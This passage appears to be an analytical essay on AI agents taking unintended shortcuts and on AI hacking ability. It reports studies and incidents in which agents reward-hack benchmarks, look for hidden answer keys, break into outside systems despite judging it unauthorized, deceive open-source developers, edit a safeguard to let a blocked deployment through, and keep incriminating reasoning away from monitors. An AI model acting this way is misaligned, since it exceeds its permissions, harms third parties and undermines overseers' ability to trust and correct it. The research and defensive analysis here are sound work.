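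Machine-checked proofs can go further. The developers write a precise specification of what the program should do, and a computer checks every step of a proof that the code does it. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, completed such a proof in 2009. Spring notes that writing a program and its proof together is easier than verifying existing software. If proofs were easier to produce, the method would be practical for more programs, but someone would still have to write the specification. If the specification allows any long password to open an account, a program that does so can still be proved correct. Spring also points out that even correctly written software can do the wrong thing when used in a setting its designers never considered.

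A few well-protected programs do not make a whole system safe. Suppose a company's network has 30 components, and an agent has a 5% chance of finding a usable flaw in each. If the chances are independent, the agent has a 79% chance of finding at least one. Removing every usable flaw from ten of the components lowers this only to 64%.

### New code and AI-written code

Before AI wrote much code, *Curves of Error* (Geer, 2019) roughly estimated how many flaws new code adds each year. At 100 billion new lines a year and 40 flaws per thousand lines, people would add 4 billion flaws annually, most of them harmless. At the vulnerability density of early Firefox, the same amount of code would add about 5 million vulnerabilities a year, roughly 50 times the number of CVE entries in 2026.

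The comparison is crude, because much new code is never exposed to attackers and software has changed since that version of Firefox. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, the world is adding vulnerabilities faster than it is recording them, let alone fixing them.

AI changes the amount of code and its quality. If developers using AI write three times as much code with half as many flaws per line, they add 50% more flaws in total. To keep the total from rising, they would have to cut the flaws per line to a third of the earlier rate. They may be able to do this for major products, because the models that write the code can also search it for flaws before release.

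Small programs are less likely to get that attention. Help Net Security describes throwaway applications that AI assistants write and deploy on request, often with flaws that never appear in any vulnerability register. An agent doing office work inside a company may deal with more such code than code examined as closely as Chrome's.

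## Whether general agents take unintended routes unasked

Unlike the early game agents, a general agent that understands its task might notice a shortcut and not take it. It would know without being told that a boat circling a lagoon is not racing. General agents would then do their work as people intended, even if software were full of usable flaws, could be copied exactly, and allowed results to be checked instantly.

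This objection is about an agent's tendency to take shortcuts, which is separate from its ability to find them. The share of tasks in which an agent takes a shortcut is the share in which it finds one, multiplied by how often it then uses it. An agent that finds shortcuts in 5% of its tasks and uses 20% of them takes one in 1% of tasks. If its successor finds them in 50% of tasks, training has to cut the rate of use from 20% to 2% to keep the total at 1%. Researchers measure both tendency and ability when the agent has to search for a shortcut, but mostly tendency when they plant one in plain view.

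### The boat race again

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on a text version of the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small puzzles from 2017 designed for game agents. One is a boat race in which the agent earns a visible reward for stepping onto arrow tiles, while a hidden score measures its progress around the track. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto one arrow tile and back off, and continued to do so after writing in its reasoning that it had been oscillating.

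This is weak evidence of cheating, although it looks like the CoastRunners case. GPT-5-mini averaged a visible reward of 9.4, while a Qwen model that completed laps averaged 24.1, so the loop was a poor way to score. The prompts also left out the goal, because Çağatan and Zhao wanted to keep the models from recognising the puzzle and recalling the right answer. When they told another version of Qwen to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still below the 48 that the lap-driving model had reached without being told.

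Good scores can also be misleading. The same Qwen model did well on a puzzle that tests whether an agent resists being switched off, but only because it mistook the off switch for an item to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models by reinforcement learning on the visible reward. That reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. The researchers think the models were already competent enough to get some reward immediately, so the models settled on the first strategy that got reward and never tried the intended one.

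### Shortcuts planted in data

A fairer test of the objection would state the task and leave an honest way to do it. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) has three machine-learning tasks of roughly this kind. The agent receives a table of training examples and a public test set, and edits a program that predicts a target from 50 features. It can score the program on the public test set any number of times before time runs out. A second test set, hidden from the agent, lacks the shortcut.

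In one task, each example comes from a source, such as a user or a device, and the target is

y = β·x + b + noise

where x is the list of features, β is a set of weights that an honest program can learn, and b is an offset peculiar to the source. The same sources appear in the training data and the public test, so a program can recover b by looking up each source's average target. The lookup is useless for the new sources in the hidden test. Another task puts near copies of the public test examples into the training data. In the last, every label is a coin flip, so no honest program can expect to beat 50% accuracy.

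Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents about 180 times each and had two language models judge the records. On average, the judges found reward hacking in 57.1% of runs. The rate was 82.5% for overlapping sources, 72.5% for near copies and 16.3% for coin flips. In half of the runs, the prompt warned against leakage, duplicates and overlapping sources, but the rate was only slightly lower, at 54.0% compared with 60.2% without the warning. Most of that difference came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference.

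Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs that both judges counted as reward hacking, but they did not always question whether it was valid. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 78% of these runs and questioned its validity in 1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 35% and submitted the result anyway, which is much closer to knowing misconduct.

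The 57.1% figure overstates how often agents cheated in the ordinary sense. The agents were told to get the best possible score on the public test, and looking up a customer's past behaviour is sensible if the same customers will come back. The judges were also told to count ordinary optimisation that happened to settle on a flawed measure. The 54.0% figure is harder to excuse, because the prompt in those runs had warned against the shortcuts the agents used.

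Prohibitions seemed to work better in a small preliminary experiment. Prasad and colleagues had agents improve a small language model, in some runs with rules against specific cheats, such as training on the test questions. Agents cheated in none of the four runs with these rules and in four of the five without them. The runs also differed in length and in the model being improved, so this is only weak evidence. In another research set-up, which required a strict scientific routine, the team saw no clear cheating even after telling agents that funding depended on the results.

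### Difficulty and training

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) found much lower rates, between 0% and 13.9%, in 13 models released mostly in 2024 and 2025. The tasks were multi-step data and programming jobs with the kinds of shortcuts people accidentally leave in such tests. In one, the agent had to extract certain records from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps without a shortcut. OpenAI's o3 listed the folder, found an index file meant for the grader, and copied the answers from it in two steps.

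Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits, but left the shortcuts unchanged. A typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12, and all 13 models took shortcuts more often. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A single increase as small as Sonnet's could be chance, but it is unlikely that all 13 rates rose by chance.

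When Thaman linked tasks into chains, exploitation rose sharply at the fifth link, the first whose result the agent could not check itself. The lack of a check seems to have encouraged agents to fake the work, although a reliable check also helps an agent find an exploit, as in Heelan's experiments.

A comparison of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek suggests that training also matters. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model, but V3's later training relied mainly on examples to imitate, while R1-Zero's used reinforcement learning. V3 exploited shortcuts at a rate of 0.6%, and R1-Zero at 13.9%. Reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap, because their later training differed in other ways too, but Thaman found differences in the same direction among the models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

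The environment also affected how often agents used exploits. When Thaman restricted their access to files, protected the grading code and verified each step, the average rate of exploitation fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed. Most of these agents could do the work without exploits and had used them because they were available.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested nine models three times each on 20 real repair tasks from three huge open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. Gui had cut off the network and removed every later version of the code, so there was no official fix to find. Nearly every model looked for one anyway, usually after it had tried to write a fix itself and got stuck. Agents searched the project's version history, then its deleted records, then the rest of the disk. One agent went looking for the original copy of the project after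 reasoning that the set-up looked like a benchmark and that the fix might survive there.

The attempts clustered on hard tasks. No model searched for the answer when the job was to correct a malformed email address or add a file-type label. Claude Opus 4.8 did not search for the answer on any task. The closest it came was querying installed packages during a build repair, which Gui regards as normal engineering.

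Gui's categories are broad: listing the system's folders counts as the most serious kind of cheating, although an engineer might do it to find a missing component. Looking for an existing fix is good practice in most jobs. Gui records only whether a model tried something in any of its three runs, so the results do not show how often models try it. Even so, the pattern of working honestly first and then searching more and more widely matches Thaman's finding about difficulty.

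Gui calls the habit a "learned shortcut" that models pick up in training environments that leak answers and keep using in environments that don't. The study did not examine how these models were trained, but OpenAI has since checked its own training records for the same cause.

### OpenAI's explanation of the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents entered Hugging Face's systems while looking for the answers to a test, Wang and colleagues' ExploitGym. In ExploitGym, an agent proves that it has exploited a flaw by retrieving a secret string, the flag. OpenAI names reward hacking as a primary driver of the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed warning signs before the breach.

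In its technical report, OpenAI traces the habit to training. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a test website with a specified update time, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, gained administrator rights, and changed the time directly. The task's automatic check accepted the result, so training reinforced the behaviour. Such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. OpenAI says it can't ensure that every task in such large runs can be solved as intended. Training on a broken task can therefore reinforce unintended solutions.

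The behaviour was also concentrated on tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Agents that were allowed to reason more were more likely to join in. Their persistence helped on hard tasks that had a solution, but on tasks without one it led them further beyond what they were allowed to do.

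The agents' reasoning shows that recognizing an action as probably forbidden did not stop them. One described the attack on an outside company as "arguably unauthorized" but continued in order to get the solution. OpenAI adds that many agents already had the correct flag but went further because they expected the grader to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the intrusion gained them nothing.

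This is a company's account of its own models. A rise in probing during training does not prove that training caused the incident, and OpenAI writes only that it may have contributed. The agents were running without the safeguards that customers' agents have. OpenAI later found that the instructions and surrounding software from its products could reduce attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold, a far larger effect than the warning had in Prasad and colleagues' tests. Perhaps a break-in is easier to recognise as forbidden than a statistical shortcut inside permitted work, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

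### Differences between models

If a general agent's tendency to cheat simply followed from its ability, the strongest models would cheat most. In Thaman's tests, however, the model that completed the most tasks took no shortcuts at all on the standard versions. Six of the 13 models show the spread:

| Model | Tasks completed correctly | Rate of exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 88.5% | 0.0% |
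| o3 (OpenAI) | 87.9% | 11.8% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 86.7% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 86.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (DeepSeek) | 81.2% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 79.5% | 0.9% |

Opus 4.5 and o3 were almost equally successful but behaved very differently, and R1-Zero, which had the highest rate of exploitation, completed fewer tasks than either. Much of the difference in behavior must therefore come from something other than ability, most likely the details of training.

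A low rate on one test does not guarantee a low rate on another. Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, had the highest rate of the seven agents that Prasad and colleagues tested, at 76.1%, while the later Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate in Gui's study. Anthropic may have changed its training between versions, but the tests also offer agents different unintended routes. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate in Prasad and colleagues' tests, at 20.8%, largely because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among its runs that did record experiments, the rate was 46.8%.

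The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. In a separate incident during one of its tests, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The test had 122 runs, divided among several models, and all 19 actions came from 10 of those runs. These counts don't measure how often each model misbehaves, because a single run can produce many actions and a model with more runs has more chances to misbehave.

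### Training the tendency down

After the July incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and strengthened its alignment training, which is meant to make models act as people intend. It released GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes Astra's better behaviour to changes throughout training, from the choice of initial data to the grading of reinforcement learning.

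OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built after the incident from some of the hardest ExploitGym problems. OpenAI hid a second copy of the flag in a nearby service outside the assignment, a decoy that security engineers call a honeypot. Breaking into it took real effort, but less than solving the assigned problem. With maximum reasoning effort and no production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs, though OpenAI's launch announcement gives 48%. Astra never attacked the decoy, and solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs.

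Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who investigated the July incident, was wary of seeing specific kinds of misbehaviour drop from common to almost absent between one model and the next. A company could get that result by correcting the failures it knew about and leaving the underlying tendency in place. OpenAI responds that it built no training environments to imitate the honeypot. It says it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and that the test checked whether that training carried over.

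AISI's own test of Astra, described in the system card, was less reassuring. AISI put Astra in simulations of difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked open-source projects outside the challenge, for example by contributing malicious code or inventing identities to win the developers' trust. Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models did. When AISI made the ban on internet use more explicit, the number fell to 2 of 500 runs.

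| | OpenAI's honeypot test | AISI's simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned task | Hardest ExploitGym problems | Difficult hacking challenges |
| Forbidden route | A planted service next to the task | Open-source projects on the internet |
| Source of the responses | Working software | Other language models |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 12%, or 0.4% with a more explicit ban |
| Earlier OpenAI models | 55.4% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Less often than Astra |

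OpenAI's test closely resembles the July incident and even uses the same set of problems, so Astra could pass it by learning only how to behave in that kind of situation. The temptation in AISI's test was different, and acting on it required deceiving people as well as breaking into software. Training may have taught Astra to leave nearby infrastructure alone without teaching it as firmly to leave strangers' projects alone.

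The effect of the explicit ban shows that Astra usually follows stated limits. When the rules didn't cover an action, it sometimes made its own decision. In AISI's simulations, Astra often requested permission, but in some runs it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Unclear limits can't fully explain this behavior, though, because Astra followed the restrictions in OpenAI's honeypot, which OpenAI presents as a test of unstated restrictions.

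Realism is a problem for both tests. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in it. If it attacked only because it thought the targets weren't real, the 12% figure overstates the danger. A model may also behave better when it suspects a test, in which case the honeypot result understates the danger. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and found that Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

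OpenAI's other tests suggest the tendency is weaker but still present. In one, an agent working on a task runs into a barrier, such as a denied access request. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built this test after it finished training Astra, and most of the situations were low-stakes.

The evidence closest to ordinary use comes from a replay of 54,218 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to its coding agent. OpenAI had Astra and Sol each produce a new final response to every task, using simulated tools, and used a monitor to flag behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. Astra received 34 flags and Sol 73. In one of Astra's cases, a user wanted an emergency change deployed from an unreviewed version of the code. A safeguard blocked this, so Astra edited the safeguard to allow an exception. Astra was flagged more often than Sol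 for searching for passwords and other credentials.

At these rates, if tasks are independent, the chance of at least one serious flag in 1,000 tasks is 47% with Astra and 74% with Sol. Halving the rate through training is a real improvement, but a company that then doubles its agents' work would expect about as many incidents as before.

The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. The monitor judged these cases by reading the models' reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there, so the replay could have missed a larger share of Astra's misconduct. The honeypot test is less affected by this problem because an attack on the planted service is visible in the agent's actions.

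## Attacks on test networks and on live systems

Researchers who measure hacking ability tell the agent to attack, so their results are weak evidence of what it would do unasked. Most of their tests also have some of the conveniences of a game. The more the agent relied on those conveniences, the less reliably its score predicts success against a live system.

### Known flaws and current software

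ExploitGym, the test whose answers OpenAI's agents took in July 2026, is game-like by design. Wang and colleagues gave the agent each program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it, and the agent could reset its target to a clean state at any time. Mythos Preview, the best model when the test came out in May 2026, exploited 157 of the 898 flaws (about 17%) with a two-hour limit for each.

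That count excludes the results most like the surprises in games. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags in total, but in 69 cases it used a different flaw from the one it was given. GPT-5.5 did the same for 90 of its 210 flags. Usually the agent noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the intended one. Less often, it decided that the intended flaw was unusable and searched for another way in. The models may have recalled some of these flaws from training.

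In an earlier test, *CyberGym* (2025), agents only had to trigger known flaws in 188 software projects. Some of their inputs triggered other flaws by accident. The researchers traced these to 17 incomplete repairs and 10 zero-days. Because the test used real programs, these unintended solutions also revealed flaws in software that people were using.

Scores on such tests have risen quickly. OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-6 Astra, as listed by the Dukakis Institute, include 42.4% on ExploitGym. This may not be comparable with the 17%, because the version that OpenAI was running in July accepted a flag no matter how the agent had obtained it. Under that rule, Mythos Preview would have scored 25%. Scores also depend on the time limit. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours instead of two, Mythos Preview kept finding exploits, while the weaker Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after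 the first half hour.

A model's high score on old flaws can greatly overstate what it can do to recently updated software. Astra scored 100% on another exploitation test, ExploitBench, but only 39.0% when OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have read about the older flaws during training, or the newer ones may have been harder to exploit.

The security company Irregular avoids part of this problem by testing models on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware that contains no planted flaws. The agent receives a goal that a program can check, and may need to find a zero-day to reach it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

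| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty levels are predictions, and they were not very accurate for these models. Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and Sol did about equally well on all but the hardest. The table is therefore a risky basis for predicting how soon a model will solve an elite challenge.

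The flaws Astra found included zero-days in a widely used database system and an up-to-date mobile device. The mobile flaw let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them. Astra tested its exploit on databases it controlled before using it on the target message. Exact copies make this kind of rehearsal possible. Astra also found a flaw in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protections, so an attacker would need a second flaw to take over an ordinary installation. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

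Results on Irregular's smaller, self-contained tasks hint at how agents might perform against live systems. Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws. At evasion, which means getting past defences unnoticed, it succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 51% for Sol. An agent doesn't need evasion in a test without defenders, so scores on such tests could keep rising even if the agent gets no better at it.

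### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Most of these tests involve a single target, but a real intruder usually has to get through several machines in turn. A cyber range reproduces this with a simulated computer network built for practising or testing attacks. The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* lists other reasons for using ranges: ordinary capture-the-flag exercises are too simple and give a poor picture of how defenders monitor a network.

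The Last Ones is a simulated company network that the UK's AISI built for testing cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes it as having about 20 machines in four sections. An attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial controls. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the attempt didn't test its ability to attack industrial equipment.

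AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

Long chains of steps can make progress look sudden. If an agent completes each step with probability *q*, and the steps are independent, it finishes all 32 with probability *q*³². A 30% chance of finishing requires a *q* of about 96.3%, and a 60% chance requires about 98.4%, so an improvement of about two percentage points per step doubles the rate of complete success. The steps on a real range differ in difficulty, but a model that never finishes may still be only slightly less reliable per step than one that often does.

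Both ranges contain deliberately placed vulnerabilities that form a path to the goal. An agent that finishes has found a route the designers knew about, much as a player finishes a level. The ranges also had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, and that the results did not settle whether it could attack well-defended ones.

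### Zero Energy

AISI then built Zero Energy, a network without a planted path. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate sections for general business, network managers and researchers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes the protections, which included a dedicated computer for administrators and software that monitors each machine for signs of attack. The US security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The models had no login details, and their only instruction was to gain administrator control of the research section.

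Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the work took five months and that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) announced that two models had succeeded.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
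| Completed runs that succeeded | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours, the figure in Engadget's headline, and cost about $50. An unrelated technical problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

To get through, the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. Of AISI's tests, Zero Energy comes closest to the unintended solutions in games, because its designers had not built in a route and did not know of one. But AISI had asked the models to break in, so only their method was unforeseen.

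Twelve successes in a row are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra could beat this network reliably. If its true success rate were 75%, it would succeed 12 times in a row only about 3% of the time. But all the runs took place on one network, and if they depended on the same weakness, the twelfth success added almost no evidence about other networks, just as triggering the same bug in Qbert a dozen times does not show that other games have bugs.

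AISI introduced one of the weaknesses by mistake when it misconfigured the range's router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying that the models unintentionally started from "a position of assumed compromise", although they still had no login details.

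The mistake resembles a simulator fault, because it let the models do something that the intended network would have prevented. But real companies also misconfigure routers, whereas a simulated robot that slides along a wall is using a shortcut that no real wall offers. The mistake makes Zero Energy weaker evidence that the models could break into a hardened network from outside, but it does not make their later progress through the network unrealistic.

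### Which limits make the range like a game

AISI lists many other limits. Only some are features that ranges share with games, while others made this test easier or concern the models.

| Condition in Zero Energy | Effect | Shared with games? |
|---|---|---|
| No security staff or AI responding to an attack | The models could fail without anyone shutting them out | Yes |
| No real users | Nobody else changed the network during the attack | Yes |
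| One narrow goal | Success was easy to check | Yes |
| Small network, with no cloud services or leftover old systems | Fewer places to search, and fewer flaws to find | Partly |
| Extra starting access | The models skipped part of the attack | No |
| Safeguards off | Nothing outside the models blocked their requests | No |
| Some Windows protections off, and no updates from September 2026 or later | More weaknesses remained usable | No |

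The absence of human defenders matters most. The range's machines had automatic protection, which limited what the models could do. But the median run lasted more than 15 hours, with no defender to notice a pattern, cut off a machine or change a password. In a company with a good security team, the models would have had to make far fewer mistakes or make most of them somewhere else, because even a small chance of detection per attempt adds up over many attempts.

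The range had no users to change things while an attack was under way, which made it easier to attack, but it also lacked the openings that unmaintained old systems give an intruder and that users create when they choose bad passwords or open malicious attachments. In the year to August 2026, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, including phishing (messages that trick people into helping an attacker) and the misuse of valid accounts, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, pointed out that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

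Safeguards can make a large difference in public use. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym with OpenAI's standard filters on, the filters stopped it before its first action in 88.2% of cases, and it made no progress towards an exploit in the remaining cases. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to overcome a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests and Sol refused 59%.

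Attackers can retry against safeguards too. If each of ten reworded requests had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, there would be a 59% chance that at least one succeeded. But real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts it considers high-risk. The provider can notice someone repeatedly testing a filter and close the account, just as a company can notice someone repeatedly testing its network. No provider can do this to people who run downloaded models on their own computers.

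Haigh judged that Zero Energy does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided, given the security practices the NCSC commonly finds. This reading is reasonable, because the range had fewer defenders than a well-run company but probably also had fewer careless mistakes than a badly run one.

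The next version of Zero Energy should make the comparison clearer. AISI plans to isolate the parts of the network more strongly and test models from starting points outside and inside the network. It is also working on ranges with active defences.

### Attacks in autumn 2026

Attacks on live networks had already increased before AISI published the Zero Energy results. In November the NCSC reported that attacks using autonomous hacking tools had risen since September. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* explains that these tools began as legitimate products that use a team of AI agents to test a company's own security. Criminals combined them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The security firm Infrawatch counted 8,105 machines running such tools, but its count does not distinguish criminals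 from legitimate testers.

The NCSC found little new in how these attacks worked, but their speed, cost and persistence had changed. Attackers were using default or leaked passwords, badly configured services and other easy openings. They were not even exploiting well-known software flaws that companies had failed to fix. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* relays the centre's warning that a weakness which might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found within minutes. Some of the attacks got into organisations' systems and disrupted their work.

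These attacks support only part of the argument from games. They show that fast, low-effort attempts and automatic checks are useful outside a laboratory, since a program can try a password and see at once whether it works. But the attackers mostly did not need unknown flaws, so the attacks do not show agents discovering such flaws in live systems.

A model that would fail on a range can still cause harm. In AISI's comparison, the best downloadable model it had tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, typically stalled after about 11 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. A full-length run with it cost about $46, and one with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker model, cost $1.19. An agent has to overcome every obstacle in one network to finish a range, but a criminal who only wants money can try thousands of networks and pursue the few that turn out to be easy. Stronger downloadable models may have appeared by the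 autumn, but attackers hardly need them to exploit default passwords.

Figures from Japan suggest a much sharper rise. Companies there must report a leak of personal data to a regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, within three to five days of discovering it. According to preliminary figures in the Nippon.com article *Double Trouble*, the commission received fewer than 200 reports a month from April to June and 830 in the first 16 days of October, so the daily rate rose about eightfold or more. Between April and mid-October, the leaks exposed some 260 million personal records. That is more than twice Japan's population, which means many people must appear more than once.

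The count may exaggerate the number of separate attacks, because many companies store data with the same suppliers and one break-in at a supplier can lead to many reports. In early October, an attack on IDC Frontier, a cloud company owned by SoftBank, disabled services for 495 companies and local governments, according to The Straits Times' *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed*. The commission's figures do not show how many of those clients reported a leak. If all of them did, this one attack would account for about 60% of October's 830 reports.

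A private count shows a smaller jump. *Surging Cyberattacks Target Data of Smaller Japanese Companies* reports that the research firm MM Research Institute recorded 454 leaks from cyberattacks in Japan between January and September, 49% more than a year earlier, and that the total reached 485 by 13 October. The daily rate in early October was only about 40% above the average for the first nine months. The firm may have learned of recent attacks late, and it may count one supplier's breach once where the regulator counts every client. Both counts show a rise, but they differ so much for October that the eightfold figure is a poor measure of how much attacks increased.

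It is also unclear how much of the rise is due to AI. The commission's count of leaks doesn't show which tools intruders used, and victims may never find out. Harumichi Yuasa of Meiji University told The Straits Times that recent incidents "appear to involve" AI that scans for weaknesses and exploits them. In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions "AI-enabled", and some of the department's services were still offline a week later, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. "AI-enabled" could mean anything from an agent carrying out the whole attack to a criminal using a chatbot to write an email.

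### What defenders gain

Defenders can run the same searches for flaws as attackers, and a system's owner can run them on a full copy of it, which outsiders often cannot make. Once the owner fixes a flaw, no attacker can use it, including those who would have found it later.

For two weeks, AISI staff used several leading models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging version of AISI's own research platform, a separate copy for testing changes. They found and fixed several real problems. The result shows that the models' skills carry over from artificial tests to a system built for real work. However, the agents searched a copy with the owner's help, and a stranger attacking the live platform would have had a harder task.

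Defenders may also get the strongest models first. AISI estimated in the summer that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the closed ones at hacking. That gap is shrinking, as AISI had measured six to ten months for models released during most of 2025. Companies can use closed models before downloadable ones catch up, while the makers try to keep criminals from misusing them, but criminals already buy stolen or resold access.

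The owner of a live system can also make it less like a game. Several of the NCSC's recommendations from November do this, though the centre may not have thought of them that way. Limits on requests per account reduce the number of attempts. Error messages that reveal nothing useful to outsiders remove the partial feedback that let the agent in the lock example solve one step at a time. The centre also recommends honeytokens, which are false passwords or files placed where no legitimate user would look. An agent that takes one sets off an alarm and may waste time on a false success, so it can no longer reliably check its own progress.

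### What slows defenders

Defenders have to find flaws and then repair them, and finding them is the more game-like part. An agent can search a copy of a system thousands of times, but somebody then has to change the live system, where a bad repair can interrupt a hospital or a payment service. Faster searching does not by itself lead to faster repairs, as the backlog of unrepaired AI-found flaws shows. Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive raises the same concern about government plans for large-scale scanning in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*. He asks whether anyone will act on the findings or whether they will "disappear into the abyss".

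Under these plans, which the NCSC calls Cyber Shield, some AI agents would search British systems for weaknesses and others would defend them in real time. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout supports the idea because human teams will struggle to keep up with automated attacks. But he warns that in hospitals and industrial plants, the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as an attack. Crashing a server is a worse mistake for a defender, who is supposed to prevent such damage, than for an attacker, who only loses an opportunity. Defenders therefore have good reason to keep a person in charge of some decisions, even though this loses some of the speed they gain from AI.

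Money and neglect also matter. In ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, says organisations have for decades "got away with doing tech on the cheap". The British government has promised £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield and £70 million for a centre that will look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Smaller companies may not have anyone to act on its findings. In Japan, MM Research Institute found that leaks at firms with 300 or fewer employees had nearly doubled in a year. More than a third of all the leaks it counted involved a contractor, cloud provider or other outside party, whose systems the affected company usually could not repair itself.

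The balance between attackers and defenders varies by organisation. A large software company that owns its code, can test it on copies and send out updates quickly may gain more from AI than its attackers do. A small firm that depends on suppliers and old equipment gains much less, while its attackers benefit fully from cheaper tools.

Organisations of the second kind have little time. Haigh expects downloadable models with hacking abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, and he advises fixing vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. If nobody can scan, update or monitor an internet-facing system, he advises replacing it or taking it offline, and assuming until then that an intruder may already be inside.

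## Physical and social settings as a test of the argument

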